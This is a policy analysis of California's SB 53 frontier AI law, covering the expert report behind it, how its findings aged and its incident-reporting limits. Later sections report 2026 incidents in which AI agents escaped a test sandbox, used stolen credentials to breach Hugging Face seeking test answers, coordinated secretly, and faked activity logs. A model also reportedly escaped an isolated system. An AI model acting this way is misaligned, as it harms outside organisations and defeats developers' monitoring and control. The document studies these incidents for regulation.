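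Differences between the New York and Californian texts also show what the report may have added to California's law. SB 53 requires a public transparency report for each new model and allows members of the public to report incidents, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists both as differences from New York's bill. The comparison is imperfect because the Californian experts published their draft in March 2025, and lawmakers in New York and Michigan could have read it. New York's eventual law is an even less useful comparison because lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53.

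### Experiments on lawmakers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding at random which lawmakers receive help with research. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that did this with 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers. Programme staff asked each office in the treatment group what evidence it needed for its work on children and families, then put together a team of suitable researchers and arranged meetings. The other offices received only publicly available research material.

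Offices in both groups introduced a total of 2,029 pieces of legislation in six months. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that about 23% more offices in the treatment group than in the comparison group introduced a bill with such language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a child and family bill, so the programme seems to have changed how offices wrote bills rather than whether they wrote any. Staff in the treatment group also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but not more valuable for making specific decisions or defending existing positions.

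Because assignment was random, the study is much better evidence of cause and effect than anything available on SB 53, but it shows a smaller effect. The researchers counted wording in bills, not laws passed or provisions changed, and a bill could qualify just by calling for more research. SB 53 would qualify because its findings cite the report, even if none of its duties came from the report. The researchers also ran the programme they were testing, which provided personal contact rather than a commissioned report.

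*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) refines the measure by separating bills that name a study design, such as a randomised trial, from bills that use other research terms. This shows more about the quality of the evidence cited, but it still doesn't show whether the evidence changed anyone's decision.

A government could test reports in a similar way by giving a summary to a random half of its legislators and comparing the amendments the two halves propose. But it could not randomise a single law, and legislators who received the summary would talk to those who had not.

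### What would have passed without the report

The report's effect on SB 53 was probably different for its wording, its content and its chance of becoming law.

| Effect on | Evidence for | Rival explanation | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several findings repeat the experts' principles almost exactly | None that is plausible for the closest matches | Large and almost certain |
| Content | Public incident reports, transparency reports for each model, criteria for reviewing thresholds | SB 1047 and company practice account for most main duties; the veto accounts for many omissions | Modest |
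| Signature | Newsom had asked for evidence, and the bill credited his own experts | He already favoured safety protocols, and the bill was much milder | Possibly the most important effect, but uncertain |

The estimate for the signature depends on what "without the report" means. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned no report, Wiener would probably have offered a milder version with published safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MultiState reports that many people expected him to return with another safety bill in 2025. The milder bill would have had a fair chance, because Newsom had written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". Its main duties would probably have resembled those of SB 53, but with different findings and perhaps no role for the public in reporting incidents.

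Now suppose that Newsom had appointed the experts but they had advised against new rules. Wiener would have had to ask the governor to overrule his own advisers, and might have settled for whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Because Newsom had commissioned the report, the experts' approval had more political value and affected the outcome more than it would have if he hadn't asked for it.

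### Commissions that delay or bury a bill

Commissioning a report can also help an official who would rather not act. Weiss noted that government agencies sometimes use research to deflect criticism, and a governor who announces a study on the day he vetoes a popular bill invites suspicion of doing the same.

The best evidence that an official commissioned a report to avoid legislating would be a record that the official had decided against legislation before choosing the experts. Weaker signs are a missing deadline, a question too broad for anyone to answer, allies who hold back bills until the report is ready, and a second study ordered after the first recommends action. An official who publishes the report promptly, responds to each recommendation and supports a bill is probably not using the report to avoid legislating.

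The experts reported on time and Newsom signed a bill that drew on their work, so he did not bury the issue, although his vague question and lack of a deadline fit the suspicion that he wanted to. It is also unclear whether the commission delayed legislation much. He vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature had finished its work for 2024, and a replacement would probably have reached him around September 2025 anyway.

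The commission may still have weakened the law by making Wiener wait and then tie his bill to what the experts would support. The best evidence of that would be a stricter draft from the winter of 2024–25 that he put aside while the commission worked. In Britain, where the promised bill never appeared, the relevant evidence is the advice ministers received before the October 2023 paper. If officials had already recommended waiting, the call for more research would look more like a justification for the decision to wait than a reason for it.

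## How the findings age and how laws provide for new evidence

The California report and SB 53 both describe AI as it was in 2025, and the British paper is older. Anyone who relies on these documents in late 2026 needs to know which findings still hold, and legislators need a way to change the law when the evidence changes.

### What went out of date and what lasted

In an October 2023 paper, UK government officials wrote that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal without human help, "currently struggle to perform most tasks", often getting stuck in loops or failing at crucial steps. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

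KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in partly by using stolen credentials. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A single incident can't show how often agents succeed at ordinary work, so it doesn't strictly refute a sentence about "most tasks". But a legislator who still believed that agents get stuck in loops would have been badly misinformed.

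The Californian finding had less time to age. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that most experts thought models could not "independently execute long-term projects, such as multi-day programming or research tasks". OpenAI's disclosure came 13 months later. The attack lasted hours, so it is not a direct test of multi-day work, but the models completed a long chain of steps in unfamiliar systems, where Bommasani and colleagues had expected their performance to decline. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the report, describes "striking advances" in mathematics and coding since SB 53 passed. Legislators should assume that the old limit no longer holds unless a recent test confirms it.

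Other findings lasted well. The British officials warned that models might be more capable than tests showed, because users often found abilities that testers had missed. In April 2026, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet.

The officials also listed inexpensive ways to improve a model after training, including adding software that helps an agent correct its mistakes and having AI systems work together. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local.

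These findings lasted because they concern the limits of testing and the ways people improve models, which change more slowly than the models themselves. A statement about what models cannot do needs a date and a description of the test it is based on. The British web page is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but a passage from 2023 still refers to "today's AI agents", so a reader could easily take "today" to mean 2025.

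### Borrowed findings are older than they look

The California report took its claim about multi-day projects from the first International AI Safety Report, which was completed on 5 December 2024. The claim was therefore at least 194 days old when the California report was published and 298 days old when Newsom signed SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues partly made up for this with a section on changes since the veto, which they extended between the draft and the final version. They quoted, for example, Google's warning that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks within a few months. Google defined this level as significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. Google was judging its own product, but its warning prepared readers for 2026 better than the borrowed summary did.

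However, the final report kept the summary. It therefore describes models as unable to carry out long projects alone, and a little later describes agents that can independently handle complex digital environments. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, but the first rests on evidence from 2024 and the second partly on newer products. With the date of the evidence beside each claim, a legislator could have seen which to trust more.

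### California's yearly review

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

Three of the department's five criteria are the practical tests that the drafters adapted from the California report, such as whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a developer. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes, and it must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

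None of the five is about how dangerous a model is. The law does require definitions to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, but another of its aims is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of development. As training runs grow, following that aim would mean raising the threshold, even though a model just below the new threshold might be more dangerous than those the law originally covered.

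A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Bommasani and colleagues put the growth in compute for leading models at about fourfold a year, while the British officials estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance each year. Suppose the legislature raises an initial threshold $T_0$ in step with the leading models. After $t$ years, a model just below the line would perform like one that originally needed

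$$E_t = T_0 \times 4^t \times 2^t = T_0 \times 8^t$$

operations. After two years, that is 64 times the original threshold. If the legislature left the number alone, it would be only four times, but the law would cover many more developers. Both growth rates are old estimates and may no longer hold. Still, the department will have to choose between following the frontier and continuing to cover models of a given capability, and the wording of the law favours the first.

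The department could also clear up an ambiguity about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The law counts the compute used in both the original training run and later changes, but doesn't make clear whether this applies when one company trains a model and another changes it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one and the original compute counted toward its total, the law might treat Airbnb as a frontier developer. If the original compute doesn't count, a company could fine-tune a powerful open model and largely avoid oversight.

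The department can only send the legislature recommendations about the definition, although Lawfare describes it as able to update the definition itself. If legislators acted on the first report in 2027 on the same schedule as SB 53, the governor would sign the change that September and it would take effect in January 2028. At least one version of SB 1047, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Arnold and Bernardo read the final version of that bill as much less flexible.

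There is little public sign of progress on the first review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page restates the legal criteria. The state's register of required reports, under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the January deadline but no filed report. The department was not late as of early December 2026, but outsiders had little basis for judging what it would recommend.

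### Scientific updates and delegated powers

The International AI Safety Report has short updates between its full editions, so it can correct the science more quickly. But the October 2025 update came out shortly after Newsom had signed SB 53, and it couldn't revise older documents that relied on the first edition.

People who write a commissioned report usually have no duty to revisit it. *Trust but Verify*, published 17 months after California's original report, partly fills this gap for the state. Two leading figures from the first report, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write it. *Trust but Verify* describes previously hypothetical risks as having become "serious, documented concerns". It also identifies a challenge that SB 53 does not fully address, the possibility that AI will fully automate its own research and development. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which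 the paper discloses. A legislature can't count on a useful follow-up like this appearing when it needs one.

The European Union's AI Act allows faster changes to the law itself. The European Commission can change the thresholds for general-purpose models without new legislation, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. California's arrangement gives elected legislators more control over who has to comply, but it is slower because even uncontroversial advice has to compete for time in the legislative session.

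### The incidents of summer 2026

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the September 2025 amendments limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The attack on Hugging Face tested that limit less than a year later.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
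|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported harm near this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
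| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three categories. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

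The fourth category is harder to decide than Snow's answer suggests. In late August, after he had spoken, METR, an AI research non-profit, and Redwood Research published an independent report. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI. The company could reply that it had switched off safety filters for a hacking test and should have expected evasion. It could also deny that the attack showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe, since the law doesn't define "materially". The state had at least enough reason to look again once the new facts were public.

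The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable answer if criminals steal a developer's payroll data, but a weaker one if the developer's own model attacks another company without instructions, because such an attack is evidence about loss of control, which the legislature named in its findings.

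Anthropic and Meta disclosed further cases of unauthorised access, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack through voluntary disclosures by the two companies and an investigation that OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

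Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a report of anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. If developers interpret the law as Snow did, the first of these annual reports may omit the most serious AI security incidents of 2026. That report is also due on the same day as the Department of Technology's recommendations, so the department can't use it in its first review unless the office shares it early.

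### Proposals to change the law

State and federal politicians responded to the attack, but their first responses did not change SB 53. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the agenda for the 10 August hearing, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the Office of Emergency Services and the security company Palo Alto Networks as speakers. At the hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, announced an investigation into the attack.

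OpenAI proposed an amendment on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking for compulsory monitoring of models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this description well, but under the quoted wording companies would have to monitor for such conduct, not report it. Unless the legislature also widened the definition of an incident, a developer could detect a similar break-in and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

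Engadget called the proposal a "180" and wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill did not yet exist that year. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully describes a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, although in July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In early September, he and two legislators from New York and Illinois called for an independently verified pact among AI companies on the pace of development, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They presented the pact as an addition to legislation because AI might advance faster than governments could act.

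A federal proposal deals with the reporting gap more directly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bill called FRONTIER that defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which can apply even if no harm has occurred. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

California could add a similar category for a model that gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. This would be narrow enough to avoid many trivial reports, since the known cases from the summer would have produced only a handful. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

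Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review requires advice only on which models and developers the law covers, not on what counts as a "critical safety incident". Legislators would have to notice that problem themselves, as they have with data breaches. Bommasani and colleagues point out that California has amended its breach notification law several times as new threats appeared.
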